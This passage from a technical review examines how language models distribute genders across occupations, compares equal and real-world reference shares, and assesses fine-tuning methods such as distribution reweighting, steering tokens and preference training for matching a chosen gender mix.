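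This explains why all five autoregressive models score between 0.116 and 0.123, although the largest has more than twenty times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the smallest. Shrestha and Srinivasan conclude that bias changes little with size. But if averaging has flattened the shares, the scores would be almost the same whatever the models had learned, so we can't tell from them whether size affects bias.

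An even split is a useful baseline for the masked models too. In occupations held mostly by men, BERT-base is further from the labour shares than the near-even Llama-3.2-3B, scoring 0.270 compared with 0.199. BERT-base can only be that much further off than an even split if it leans towards women in some of these occupations. In occupations held mostly by women, it is closer to the labour shares than the Llama model, scoring 0.040 compared with 0.108.

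This is surprising, because Bartl and colleagues found that BERT associates occupations held mostly by men with male words. The two studies use different templates and occupations, but Shrestha and Srinivasan's use of sums may also contribute to the discrepancy, since a few rare female words can outweigh the rest.

### Direct answers, first words and stories

Sampling avoids these problems because it counts what a model writes. *Controlling Distributional Bias* used prompts such as "What is the gender of the [occupation]?", with 100 wordings for each of 14 US occupations. With 100 answers per occupation, a model equally likely to answer male or female would still have an MAE of about 0.04 against the equal reference, so sampling error explains little of the MAEs of 0.31 and 0.36.

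The study also measured the models in two other ways. It read the probabilities of words such as "Male" and "Female" at the start of an answer, and it asked for short stories about a day in a worker's life, which another language model then labelled by gender. Each cell shows the MAE against the US labour shares and then against equal shares:

| Model | Sampled answers | First-word probabilities | Stories |
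|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.13 / 0.31 | 0.30 / 0.26 | 0.26 / 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.13 / 0.36 | 0.23 / 0.26 | 0.23 / 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.16 / 0.30 | 0.29 / 0.30 | 0.23 / 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.31 / 0.27 | 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.20 / 0.33 |

The first-word probabilities for these models are not consistent with the sampled answers, although *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* describes them as consistent. Qwen2.5-7B's sampled answers are much closer to the labour shares than to equal shares, while its first-word probabilities are slightly closer to equal shares.

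A likely reason for the difference is that many answers begin with other words, such as "The gender of". If so, the probabilities of "Male" and "Female" as first words describe only some of the answers. The sampling settings can't explain the difference, because they left the model's probabilities unchanged.

All four models were further from equal shares in their stories than in their direct answers. For the two larger models, the error against the labour shares also rose, from 0.13 to about 0.25. An audit that uses only direct questions could therefore overstate a model's accuracy when people use it for fiction.

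All four models' stories are closer to the labour shares than to equal shares, but a model can be closer to the labour shares without following them. If a model gives every worker in an occupation the gender that holds most of the jobs, its MAE is 0.50 against the equal reference and always lower against the real-world one. When that gender holds more than 75% of the jobs, the model's real-world MAE is also lower than that of a model that picks each worker's gender by coin flip.

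### One gender for almost everyone

Models often give nearly every person in an occupation the same gender, a pattern that Van der Linden and colleagues call modal generation. The researchers asked four models for more than a million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations, using the prompt "Generate a profile for: [occupation] in the United States". Each profile had seven fields, including name, age, gender and a short biography. The researchers compared the results with the 2023 labour table.

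One of their measures is entropy, which describes how varied the genders are within an occupation. If p is the share of women, the entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 1 for an even split and 0 if everyone has the same gender. For dental assistants in the labour table, it is 0.40. The last column of the table shows a single split with the same entropy as the average:

| Source | Share of the most common gender in the median occupation | Average entropy | Equivalent split |
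|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-medium | 100% | 0.15 | 98/2 |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 0.30 | 95/5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 0.45 | 91/9 |
| US workforce | not given | 0.66 | 83/17 |

The fourth model, DeepSeek V3.1, also gave every profile the same gender in the median occupation. Gemini varied more than the others, but in 20 of the 41 occupations one gender made up over 90% of its profiles.

The format of the profiles may contribute to this. The name comes first, so when a model fills in the fields in order, the name has usually determined the gender before the model reaches the gender field. If it generates mostly the same few names for an occupation, nearly all the profiles will have the same gender. Van der Linden and colleagues used only one prompt, so they could not test this. They suggest comparing prompts for "a typical" engineer and "a random" one, but providers have since retired some of the model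 versions they used.

Entropy does not depend on which gender is more common, so a model can have low entropy because it exaggerates a real majority or because it reverses one. A model that makes every truck driver a man and every chef a woman has zero entropy for both occupations, although most truck drivers are men and only 23% of US chefs are women.

Reversals were fairly common. Among the 164 combinations of model and occupation, 27 had a majority of the opposite gender from the workforce. In 20 of these, a model wrote mostly women in an occupation that mostly men hold. All four models did so for chefs, with between 59% and 100% women. Gemini had the most reversals, ten in all:

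| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Women in Gemini's profiles |
|---|---|---|
| software developer | 20% | 85% |
| engineer | 15% | 78% |

An even split would be closer to the labour shares than these profiles are. For software developers, the profiles are also further from an even split than the workforce is. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that Google's efforts to make Gemini's output more diverse went too far. Their evidence is indirect because it comes from Google's public account of a problem with Gemini's image generator, not from a comparison of the model before and after training for diversity.

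### Overall shift and stereotype exaggeration

Van der Linden and colleagues also separate two ways in which the share of women can be wrong. A model may write too many or too few women in general, which they call a systematic shift. It may also make the differences between occupations larger than they are, which they call stereotype exaggeration. They estimate both with a logistic regression:

ln [model share / (1 − model share)] = α + β × (real-world share − 36%)

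All shares are shares of women, and 36% is the share in the median occupation of the test. For that occupation the last term is zero, so α alone determines the predicted share. The value of β determines how quickly the prediction rises as the real-world share goes up. For the four models together, α is −0.85 and β is 13.26, which gives these predictions:

| Women in the workforce | Predicted share of women in the profiles |
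|---|---|
| 16% | 3% |
| 26% | 10% |
| 36% | 30% |
| 46% | 62% |
| 56% | 86% |

The profiles show stereotype exaggeration. Two occupations whose workforces are 26% and 46% women, a gap of 20 points, differ by about 50 points in the profiles.

In the regression, the share of women at the median occupation is also six points too low. But in van der Linden and colleagues' simple average over all the occupations, women are modestly overrepresented. They do not explain the disagreement, but their published figures suggest two causes.

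The regression's shift and the simple average can easily differ in sign, partly because the regression gives the shift at a single point on a steep curve. The predicted share of women equals the real share at about 39%. The curve shows too few women below that point and too many above it. At 36% the shift is −6 points, but at 46% it would be +16. The simple average covers occupations on both sides of the 39% point and includes the large reversals.

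The other cause is that the main results come from a robust regression, which gives unusual occupations less weight. For Gemini, the ordinary regression predicts 37% women in the median occupation, one point above the workforce, while the robust regression predicts 28%, eight points below. The occupations that lose weight probably include reversals such as engineers, where Gemini wrote far more women than the curve predicts. For the other three models, both regressions put women 7 to 11 points above their real share. The combined result also comes from the robust regression, so the same weighting may explain its negative sign.

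The direction of the shift is also less certain than the published significance levels suggest. Those levels come from testing whether α differs from zero, which corresponds to 50% women, not 36%. In the ordinary regressions, the margins of error include a share of about 36% for all four models. The evidence for exaggeration is stronger, at least for GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek, whose curves are steep in both versions, while Gemini's is much flatter.

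### More women after each stage of training

To find out where an excess of women comes from, researchers need to test a model at different points in its training. The developers of commercial models rarely publish the intermediate versions, but the Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* compared four versions of OLMo 3 7B:

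- the base model, which has only learned to continue text
- a version trained on example answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning)
- a version trained further on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization)
- a final version trained on tasks whose answers a program can check (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards)

Each version wrote 2,400 stories about the study's 15 occupations from prompts that didn't state the worker's gender. A second model then labelled the worker's gender in each story. Its labels were right 90.5% of the time on other stories whose prompts did state the gender.

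The odds of a female character rose after every stage. The last two columns convert the odds ratios into shares for two invented starting points:

| Version | Odds of a woman relative to the base model (95% interval) | Share if the base model wrote 50% women | Share if the base model wrote 10% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 (1.72 to 3.11) | 70% | 20% |
| preference optimization | 2.77 (1.65 to 4.65) | 73% | 24% |
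| reinforcement learning | 3.14 (2.14 to 4.62) | 76% | 26% |

The intervals overlap a great deal, so the rise over the base model is much clearer than the differences between the later stages. Some of that rise could come from a difference in prompts. A base model can't follow instructions, so the researchers gave it the opening of a story to continue, while they gave the other versions a direct request.

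The training data don't explain the jump either. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. The base model already overrepresented women relative to the workforce in nearly all of 84 candidate occupations, and later training increased that excess.

Occupation affected the odds of a female character far more than the stage of training did. The odds were 8.2 times as high for secretaries as for artists, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists. This made them more than a thousand times as high for secretaries as for carpenters, whereas all the later training only tripled them.

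This regression cannot show whether the order of the occupations stayed the same, because it assumes that each occupation has the same effect at every stage. But the separate rates for each version show that mostly male occupations remained the least likely to get a female character. In the most heavily male occupations, the model's share of female characters was no higher than women's share of the workforce.

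*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* also found that higher temperatures, which make a model's choice of words more random, lowered the odds of a female character. One would expect this if most of the model's probabilities favour women, since more randomness moves them towards an even split. A developer can therefore change the gender mix by adjusting the temperature, without any training.

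### More women in the same order

Chen and colleagues found a similar combination in ten models from Google, OpenAI and Meta. They asked each model for the opening of a story and the main character's full name, then inferred the character's gender from the name. Women made up about 65% to over 80% of the characters, depending on the model. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 of the 106 occupations, while men reached that level in only five.

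They suspected that training models to be helpful and harmless was responsible, and compared GPT-4o with GPT-2 XL, a model from before such training was common. Men were the main characters in 82% of GPT-2 XL's stories. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one with OLMo, because GPT-4o also differs from GPT-2 XL in size, age and training text.

To compare the order of the occupations, Chen and colleagues used Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of occupations and checks whether two rankings put them in the same order. A value of 1 means that all pairs agree, and 0 means that half of them do, as expected by chance. They compared each model's ranking with the US workforce and with a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female an occupation seemed:

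| Model | Tau with the workforce | Tau with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.46 |

All ten models agreed more with the ratings than with the workforce data, but the difference was usually small. GPT-4o put about 78% of pairs in the same order as the ratings and 77% in the same order as the workforce data. The workforce data are also less detailed, which may lower the models' agreement with them. For example, they put writers and authors in one category, while the ratings separate them. The evidence that models keep a stereotyped order is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they follow people's beliefs instead of the workforce.

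An increase in women that leaves the order unchanged affects the two references differently. Suppose a model starts with the real-world shares and then triples the odds of a woman in every occupation:

| Occupation | Women before | Women after | Gap from equal shares, before → after | Gap from real-world shares, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 15% | 35% | 35 → 15 points | 20 points |
| chief executive | 33% | 60% | 17 → 10 points | 27 points |
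| dental assistant | 92% | 97% | 42 → 47 points | 5 points |

The change moves engineers and chief executives closer to the equal reference but dental assistants further from it. It moves all three occupations further from the real-world reference. A developer would need more men among dental assistants to match the equal reference, and fewer women in all three occupations to match the real-world one.

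### The same occupation under different prompts

In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, Kalhor and Bahrak (2025) asked four models to suggest a name for someone with a given occupation, 100 times for each of ten occupations, in Persian and in English. All four gave almost no female names for engineers, plumbers or carpenters. One of them was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote too many women overall in Chen and colleagues' stories.

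Kalhor and Bahrak measured the imbalance with an index that averages |2p − 1| over occupations, where p is the share of female names. The index is twice the MAE against the equal reference. Gemini's index was close to 1, so its MAE was close to 0.50, the highest possible value. Like entropy, the index does not show which gender is more common.

Some of Kalhor and Bahrak's prompts began with "My friend is", which sounds like a description of a real person, while Chen and colleagues asked for a fictional main character. A model might reasonably treat the first as a request to guess a real person's gender and the second as a free choice. No study has tested whether this difference matters by giving the same models both prompts for the same occupations. Ten occupations are also too few for a general conclusion.

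Results for software developers differ just as much. The figure of 8% women mentioned earlier came from one model's answers to a direct question, while Gemini 2.5's profiles were 85% women. Both the models and the prompts differ, so the figures do not show how much each contributes to the gap. To find out how far a product is from either reference, its developer has to measure it with the requests its own users make.

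## Training a model towards a chosen distribution

If a model's output is too far from the chosen reference, a developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a narrow purpose after its main training is finished. Training needs a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to the goal. The usual losses score one text at a time, which works badly for a target that only a large number of texts can meet. Researchers have tried several ways around this. In two of the studies, they trained language models towards both equal and real-world shares, and in both, equal shares were mostly easier to reach.

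### Reweighting a model's texts

Khalifa and colleagues worked with a version of GPT-2, an early autoregressive model, that wrote Wikipedia-style biographies. Only about 7% of the biographies were about women. The researchers wanted to raise this share to 50% while otherwise changing the model as little as possible, and they measured the change by the KL divergence of the new distribution over texts from the original.

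Only one distribution meets both conditions:

new probability of a text ∝ original probability × exp(λ × φ)

The feature φ is 1 if the text is about a woman and 0 otherwise. The number λ sets the strength of the correction, and the symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their total so that they add up to one. With 7% women at the start, the calculation has three steps:

1. For an even split, the weight of the texts about women has to rise from 0.07 to 0.93, the weight of all the others. The factor is 0.93 / 0.07 = 13.3, so λ = ln 13.3 = 2.59.
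2. The weights now add up to 1.86. Dividing by this total gives each group a share of 50%. A text about a woman becomes 7.1 times as probable as before, and any other text 0.54 times as probable.
3. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.5 × ln(0.50 / 0.07) + 0.5 × ln(0.50 / 0.93) = 0.67 nats.

No other way of reaching 50% gives a smaller divergence. The divergence has two parts, the change in each gender's overall share of texts and the change in the relative probabilities of texts about the same gender. The 50% target fixes the first part at 0.67 nats. The second part is zero here, because multiplying the probability of every text about a woman by the same factor leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

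This target controls only the overall share of women. The correction multiplies the odds that the model writes about a woman by 13.3 in every occupation. If the original model wrote 2% women among engineers and 60% among nurses, the ideal corrected model would write 21% and 95%, which would move nurses further from an even split.

### From the formula to a model that writes

The formula assigns a weight to a complete text, but an autoregressive model generates text one word at a time. Khalifa and colleagues therefore trained a second model to approximate the reweighted distribution. Their algorithm initially draws texts from the original model and raises the second model's probability of each one in proportion to its weight, so at first a biography of a woman counts 13.3 times as much as any other. Whenever the second model gets closer to the target distribution than the model supplying the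 texts, the algorithm switches to drawing texts from the current version of the second model.

The share of women rose from 7.4% to 35.6% in the paper's main account of the experiment, or to 36.7% in its results table, both well short of 50%. Another experiment had four subject-matter targets at once. Biographies of scientists rose from 1.5% to about 20% and those of artists from about 10% to 32%, against a target of 40% each. Business and sports, with targets of 10% each, ended at 10.2% and 11.9%.

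Four more experiments combined a target of 50% women with a requirement that every biography be about one field. This comes closer to distributional parity, since it sets a reference for a single kind of work:

| Field | Texts about the field, before → after (target 100%) | Texts about women, before → after (target 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| sports | 17.5% → 92.9% | 7.4% → 31.9% |
| art | 11.4% → 88.6% | 7.4% → 36.6% |
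| business | 10.1% → 82.4% | 7.4% → 37.7% |
| science | 1.2% → 74.7% | 7.4% → 28.8% |

The shortfall comes from the model's imperfect imitation of the formula rather than from the formula itself. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, added a filter to the trained science model. The filter compares each finished text's weight under the formula with the model's probability of generating it, and tends to reject texts that the model generates too often. When the filter kept one text in ten, 44.8% of the biographies were about women and 99.7% were about scientists. When it kept one in a thousand, the figures were 49.5% and 99.8%. A developer can therefore get close to the target without further training, but has to generate at least ten texts for each one kept.

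Khalifa and colleagues also tried rewarding single texts instead. In a test that required very positive texts, they rewarded a model for writing whatever scored highest under the reweighted formula, and all 10,000 texts they sampled from it were the same sentence. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) later extended the original algorithm to other measures of distance, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and its tests included gender balance. Most of those tests used a GPT-2 with only 117 million parameters.

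### Training on the bias score

Shrestha and Srinivasan used their bias score as the loss. They could calculate it directly from a model's probabilities, so they didn't need to generate texts. They trained separate models for the equal and real-world reference distributions.

They split both the occupations and the templates so that a model could not succeed by memorizing. Of the 225 occupations, 146 were used for training, 34 for choosing settings and 45 for the final test. Training used the templates "is", "works as" and "wants to become", while the test used "applied for the position of", "had a good day at work" and "started a career as". The 11 word pairs were the same throughout.

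For the equal reference, the plain bias score was enough. It fell by more than 99% in all three masked models, on occupations and templates that the models had not seen in training. For the real-world reference, Shrestha and Srinivasan worried that the occupations with the largest errors would dominate. In BERT-base, the average error was 0.232 for occupations held mostly by men but only 0.038 for those held mostly by women. They therefore made three changes:

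1. **Divide by a running average.** Each training batch contains occupations from only one group. The method divides the batch's error by a moving average of that group's errors, so an error of 0.232 in the first group counts about as much as one of 0.038 in the second.
2. **Adjust the weight of each group.** Groups with large or unstable errors are meant to get smaller weights, so that the model changes more cautiously.
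3. **Add a language-modelling loss.** The model also has to predict the ordinary words in the training sentences, which discourages it from forgetting how to do so.

The weights in the second change are almost certainly constant in practice. Each weight is a multiple of the group's average error, with a lower limit of 0.8 for groups with large errors and 1.0 for the others. The formula would rise above these limits only if the average error exceeded 0.8, and the averages that Shrestha and Srinivasan report for masked models are all below 0.3.

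The table shows the bias score against real-world shares. The figures in brackets show how much worse each model became at predicting hidden words in GAP, the collection of Wikipedia passages that Bartl and colleagues used:

| Model | Before training | Plain bias score | With adaptive weighting | With adaptive weighting and language-modelling loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.107 | 0.039 (7%) | 0.036 (20%) | 0.043 (7%) |
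| BERT-base | 0.136 | 0.048 (7%) | 0.044 (17%) | 0.045 (10%) |
| BERT-large | 0.076 | 0.030 (15%) | 0.030 (56%) | 0.027 (28%) |

All versions reduce the bias score by roughly 60% to 67%. The plain version is nearly as good overall as the more elaborate ones and usually damages the model less. For DistilBERT, it beats the full version on the bias score and does the same amount of damage to the model.

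The adaptive weighting spreads the improvement more evenly. In BERT-base, plain training increased the error for occupations held mostly by women by 10%, while the full version reduced it by 2%. In DistilBERT, plain training reduced the error for these occupations by 43% and the full version reduced it by 56%.

An average error of 0.036 is substantial. For dental assistants, it would mean estimating about 78% women instead of 92%. But a model that gave women and men exactly equal shares would have an average error of about 0.12 on the same test, so the trained models have learned a good deal about which occupations have more women and which have more men.

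### A near-perfect score from a damaged model

For comparison, Shrestha and Srinivasan trained the same masked models with AttenD, which equalizes attention between the two words in each pair. Attention determines how much each word in a sentence affects how the model processes the others. AttenD reduced the bias score measured against equal shares by 96% to 99.7%, almost as much as their own method.

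But after AttenD, the average loss of DistilBERT and BERT-base when predicting a hidden word in GAP rose from about 0.5 to 10.8. A loss of 0.5 means that a model typically gives the correct word a probability of about 60%. A loss of 10.8 is worse than the loss of about 10.3 that a model would have if it gave the same probability to each of the roughly 30,000 entries in BERT's vocabulary.

This casts doubt on the bias score too. If a model ignores the sentence, hiding the occupation doesn't change the probability of "she" or "he", so all its association scores are zero and it satisfies pairwise parity perfectly. The near-zero bias score may show only that the model no longer responds to the occupation or anything else in the sentence.

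AttenD's developers reported that their models kept their performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The two results are compatible, because researchers normally train a model further on each GLUE task before testing it. A good GLUE score therefore shows that a model can still learn these tasks, but doesn't show that it can still predict words.

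### What the Llama scores may hide

Shrestha and Srinivasan also trained two Llama models towards real-world shares, changing only a small set of added parameters. The bias score fell by 54% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 0.123 to 0.057, and by 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.118 to 0.051. In occupations with a nearly even gender split, the score worsened slightly, from 0.001 to 0.003 or 0.004.

If the method averages the loss over tokens, these results have the same weakness as the scores before training. Training a model until the flattened shares match the chosen distribution would then make the true probabilities extreme.

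For a pair of nine-token sentences about a dental assistant, the flattened shares would match the 92/8 reference only if the "she" version were more probable than the "he" version by a factor of 11.5 per token, or about 3.5 billion over the whole sentence. The trained models did not reach this ratio. In occupations held mostly by women, Llama-3.1-8B's average error after training was 0.057, which for dental assistants would mean a flattened share of about 73% women. Even that share would require the "she" sentence to be more than 7,000 times as probable as the "he" sentence.

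Shrestha and Srinivasan did not collect stories or answers from the trained models, so it is unknown whether this happened. If it did, the training improved the bias score but made modal generation worse. Developers who use this method on an autoregressive model should count genders in generated text before trusting the score.

### Drawing the gender before writing the answer

Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, split the task in two. The model first draws a gender at random with the right probabilities, and then writes an answer that fits. To make this possible, they add a steering token for each gender, a marker that the model produces before its answer. The method works as follows:

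1. **Build the examples.** For each occupation, collect 100 answers in the reference proportions. For dental assistants, 92 would describe a woman and 8 a man. Put the matching steering token in front of each answer, and pair the result with a rejected example of the other gender.
2. **Set the odds.** Train the model so that its probabilities for the steering tokens match the reference. The loss is the KL divergence between the two.
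3. **Tie the answer to the token.** Train the model on the accepted and rejected examples with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which raises the probability of accepted texts and lowers that of rejected ones.
4. **Generate.** Draw a steering token according to the model's probabilities, then let the model continue from there.

The second step solves the original problem because the loss applies to the probabilities rather than to any one answer. The form of the token hardly matters, since the numbers 0 and 1 worked about as well as "man" and "woman" or "he" and "she".

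For Qwen2.5-7B, the average MAE fell from 0.267 to 0.085 across six tasks, two of which concerned race and sentiment. For the four gender tasks alone, the average fell from 0.22 to 0.07. These are the results for the 14 US occupations when the researchers asked directly for a worker's gender:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, real-world | Qwen2.5-7B, equal | Llama-3.1-8B, real-world | Llama-3.1-8B, equal |
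|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| shares stated in the prompt | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| supervised fine-tuning | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| direct preference optimization | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| steering tokens | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers. For the equal reference, it did slightly better than steering tokens, and its MAE of 0.05 was close to the 0.04 that sampling error alone would produce. It may therefore be enough for a developer who wants equal shares in short answers. Steering tokens were worth the extra effort for the real-world reference, where supervised fine-tuning made both models worse.

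Jiang and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. Removing the KL loss on the tokens raised Qwen2.5-7B's MAE for the equal reference in UK occupations from 0.05 to 0.50, while without KTO it was 0.04. KTO made the largest difference for real-world US shares, where removing it raised the MAE from 0.09 to 0.28.

### Why preference training collapses to one gender

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a standard way to train chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers. With the equal reference, it led all four models to give every worker in an occupation the same gender in both countries, which resulted in the MAE of 0.50. Jiang and colleagues explain that DPO pushes a model towards a single best answer, whereas matching a distribution requires several answers in the right proportions.

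The mathematics of DPO makes this more precise. Suppose that only two answers are possible, and that p is the share of training pairs in which "woman" is the preferred one. The loss is lowest when:

odds of "woman" after training = odds before × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

The setting β controls how far the model can move from its starting point, and is commonly 0.1. For dental assistants, p is 0.92, so p / (1 − p) is 11.5. With β = 0.1, DPO pushes the model to multiply the odds of "woman" by 11.5 to the tenth power, or about 40 billion. The 92 pairs count as strong evidence that "woman" is the better answer, rather than as a target of writing it 92% of the time. With β = 1 and an even starting split, the same formula would give exactly 92%.

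The formula does not explain the collapse under the equal reference. There, p is 0.50, so the DPO loss is lowest when the odds stay unchanged. But the loss rises little as the model drifts from this point. With β = 0.1, multiplying the odds by 22,000 raises the average loss only from 0.69 to 0.81. A chance imbalance among the pairs might therefore be enough to push the model towards one gender, though Jiang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

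Replacing KTO with DPO in the paper's method also led to an MAE of 0.50 in some tasks, even with the KL loss on the steering tokens. The paper attributes KTO's greater stability to the way it scores accepted and rejected examples separately, without forcing the gap between them to grow.

### Stories and unseen occupations

The success with direct answers did not extend to fiction. Jiang and colleagues also tested "day in the life" stories, and the mix of genders hardly changed. The table shows the MAE for US occupations without training and with steering tokens:

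| Model | Real-world reference | Equal reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26 → 0.26 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 → 0.28 | 0.32 → 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 → 0.25 | 0.38 → 0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.33 → 0.32 |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's existing associations between gender and occupation are harder to override in longer texts. The stories must have missed the target mix either because the token probabilities were wrong for story prompts or because the gender in the stories did not follow the tokens. In direct answers, the gender closely followed the token, but the study does not report whether this was also true of stories.

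Steering tokens did change the mood of the stories. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the error in the balance of positive, negative and neutral stories fell from 0.30 to 0.13. The method can therefore influence long texts, and the difficulty seems specific to gender.

The models transferred better to new occupations. Jiang and colleagues trained models on 25 UK occupations and tested them on the 14 US ones, asking for the gender directly. Against real-world shares, the MAE was between 0.08 and 0.10 for all four models, about as low as after training on the US occupations. Against equal shares, it was 0.05 and 0.06 for the Qwen models but 0.13 and 0.12 for the Llama models, which did better with supervised fine-tuning.

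The two lists differ considerably, although the researchers do not say that the lists share no occupations. Shrestha and Srinivasan's test is stricter in that no test occupation appeared in training, but weaker in that it measured probabilities in templates rather than what the models write.

### Why real-world shares are harder to learn

To produce equal shares, a model only has to learn to ignore the occupation, and the same rule works for nurses, engineers and jobs that weren't in the training data. Matching real-world shares requires a different number for each occupation. If an occupation wasn't in the training data, the model has to estimate its number from information it already has about the job and from similar jobs in that data.

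*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) analyses what happens when a model learns a distribution from a limited number of examples. The result depends partly on the starting model's overlap with the target, which is the chance that one draw from each gives the same outcome. If this overlap is higher than the chance that two draws from the target agree, the trained model tends to vary too little.

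For software developers, for example, the real-world target is 21% women, and one of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested began at 8%. Two draws from the target agree on gender 67% of the time, but a draw from the model and a draw from the target agree 74% of the time. The analysis therefore predicts too little variety after training. With two genders and an equal target, both chances are always 50%, whatever the model's starting distribution, so this source of error disappears.

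This fits the overall pattern but not the whole result. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the share of female software developers from 8% to 2%, although 21% of the example answers described women. If the model had merely kept some of its original behavior, the share would have ended up between 8% and 21%. Proportions in the training data are evidently a poor guide to proportions in the output, as *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* also found when it compared OLMo's stories with its training data.

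### Rewarding what a model writes too rarely

Newer research adapts reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) starts from a popular version that draws a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Rewarding the whole group for matching the reference fails under this method, because every answer gets the same reward, so none is better than average and the model learns nothing.

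Their solution gives each answer a reward of its own:

reward = 2 × (reference share of this outcome − its share among the other answers)

Suppose the reference is 92% women and a model describes 20 women and one man in 21 answers. For each answer about a woman, 95% of the other answers are also about women, so the reward is 2 × (0.92 − 0.95) = −0.06. For the answer about the man, none of the other answers are about men, so the reward is 2 × (0.08 − 0) = 0.16. Subtracting the group's average reward leaves about 0.21 for the answer about the man and about −0.01 for each answer about a woman. The model therefore becomes more likely to write about men, and the correction shrinks as its output approaches the reference.

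The method needs some variety in the model's answers to start with. If all 21 answers describe women, they all get the same reward and the model again learns nothing. A model that describes a man 1% of the time will produce at least one such answer in 47% of groups of 64, but at 0.1% this falls to 6%. Modal generation could therefore slow training in the occupations that need it most.

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on distributions stated in the prompt, such as that of a biased coin, but did not test gender. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 68% before training and 4% afterwards. For kinds of distribution the model had not seen in training, the typical remaining error was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training took one to three hours on a graphics processor.

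Image generators can learn from a batch in a similar way. Shen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, generate a batch of images and use a classifier to estimate the gender of each face. They then assign each image a target gender so that the batch matches the reference with as little change as possible. If a batch shows only men and the reference is an even split, the faces that look most female are the most likely to get "woman" as their target. The method greatly reduced gender bias, even for occupations in unfamiliar settings and art styles.

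### Prompts, temperature and random draws

Stating the reference in the prompt takes much less compute than training, but it mostly fails. When Jiang and colleagues told models what percentage of the answers should be male, the average error over the six tasks rose for all four models, though there were exceptions, such as Llama-3.1-8B with the equal reference. Asking the models to "follow real-world statistics" also increased the error in all eight comparisons.

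Each answer comes from a separate conversation, so the model cannot count how many women it has already described. It has to pick a gender at random each time, with the chosen probabilities. Arabi and colleagues found that models do this badly even when they can describe the distribution correctly. The best method they tried without training removed only 19% of the error. Larger models that had not been trained towards the distribution did no better than the small one.

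When a model has two possible answers, raising the temperature moves their shares towards 50% but can never turn a majority into a minority. For example, 78% of Gemini's profiles of engineers were women, and no temperature could bring that share down to the real-world 15%.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) compared adjusting the temperature with fine-tuning on survey questions, using people's answers as the reference. Before fine-tuning, the average distance from people's answers was 0.22 for a Llama model with a billion parameters. The best single temperature reduced it to 0.17. Fine-tuning on the share of people who gave each answer reduced it to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen.

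A developer can also leave the random draw to ordinary software. A program picks "woman" with a probability of 92%, adds the word to the request, and sends it to the model. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) used this approach with Llama models trained to write short biographies, stating a gender in each prompt to set the gender shares to 50/50 or 75/25. Steering tokens work on the same principle but, unlike a word in the prompt, they require access to the model's parameters, which most commercial providers do not give.

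The program has to recognize that a request involves an occupation and leaves the gender open. Shen and colleagues criticize a similar method for image generators because it works only for occupations on a prepared list. The program could also go wrong if a user has already named the character or wants the gender to stay unstated. Jiang and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison, although it might help with stories, where steering tokens failed.

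### Side effects on general ability

Most of these studies report little damage to a model's other abilities. Shrestha and Srinivasan found that the two Llama models became 1% to 6% worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, and scored about the same as before on five sets of benchmarks. Their masked models kept their GLUE scores, but AttenD's developers reported the same for models trained with their method, so a stable GLUE score is only weak evidence that a model's other abilities are undamaged.

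Jiang and colleagues tested their Qwen models on four benchmarks. The larger model's score in mathematics went from 81.4% to 81.1%, and its score for following instructions fell from 67.6% to 65.2%. Its score stayed at 26.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%. The MMLU result can't show whether the training did any harm, because the score was barely above chance beforehand and had little room to fall.

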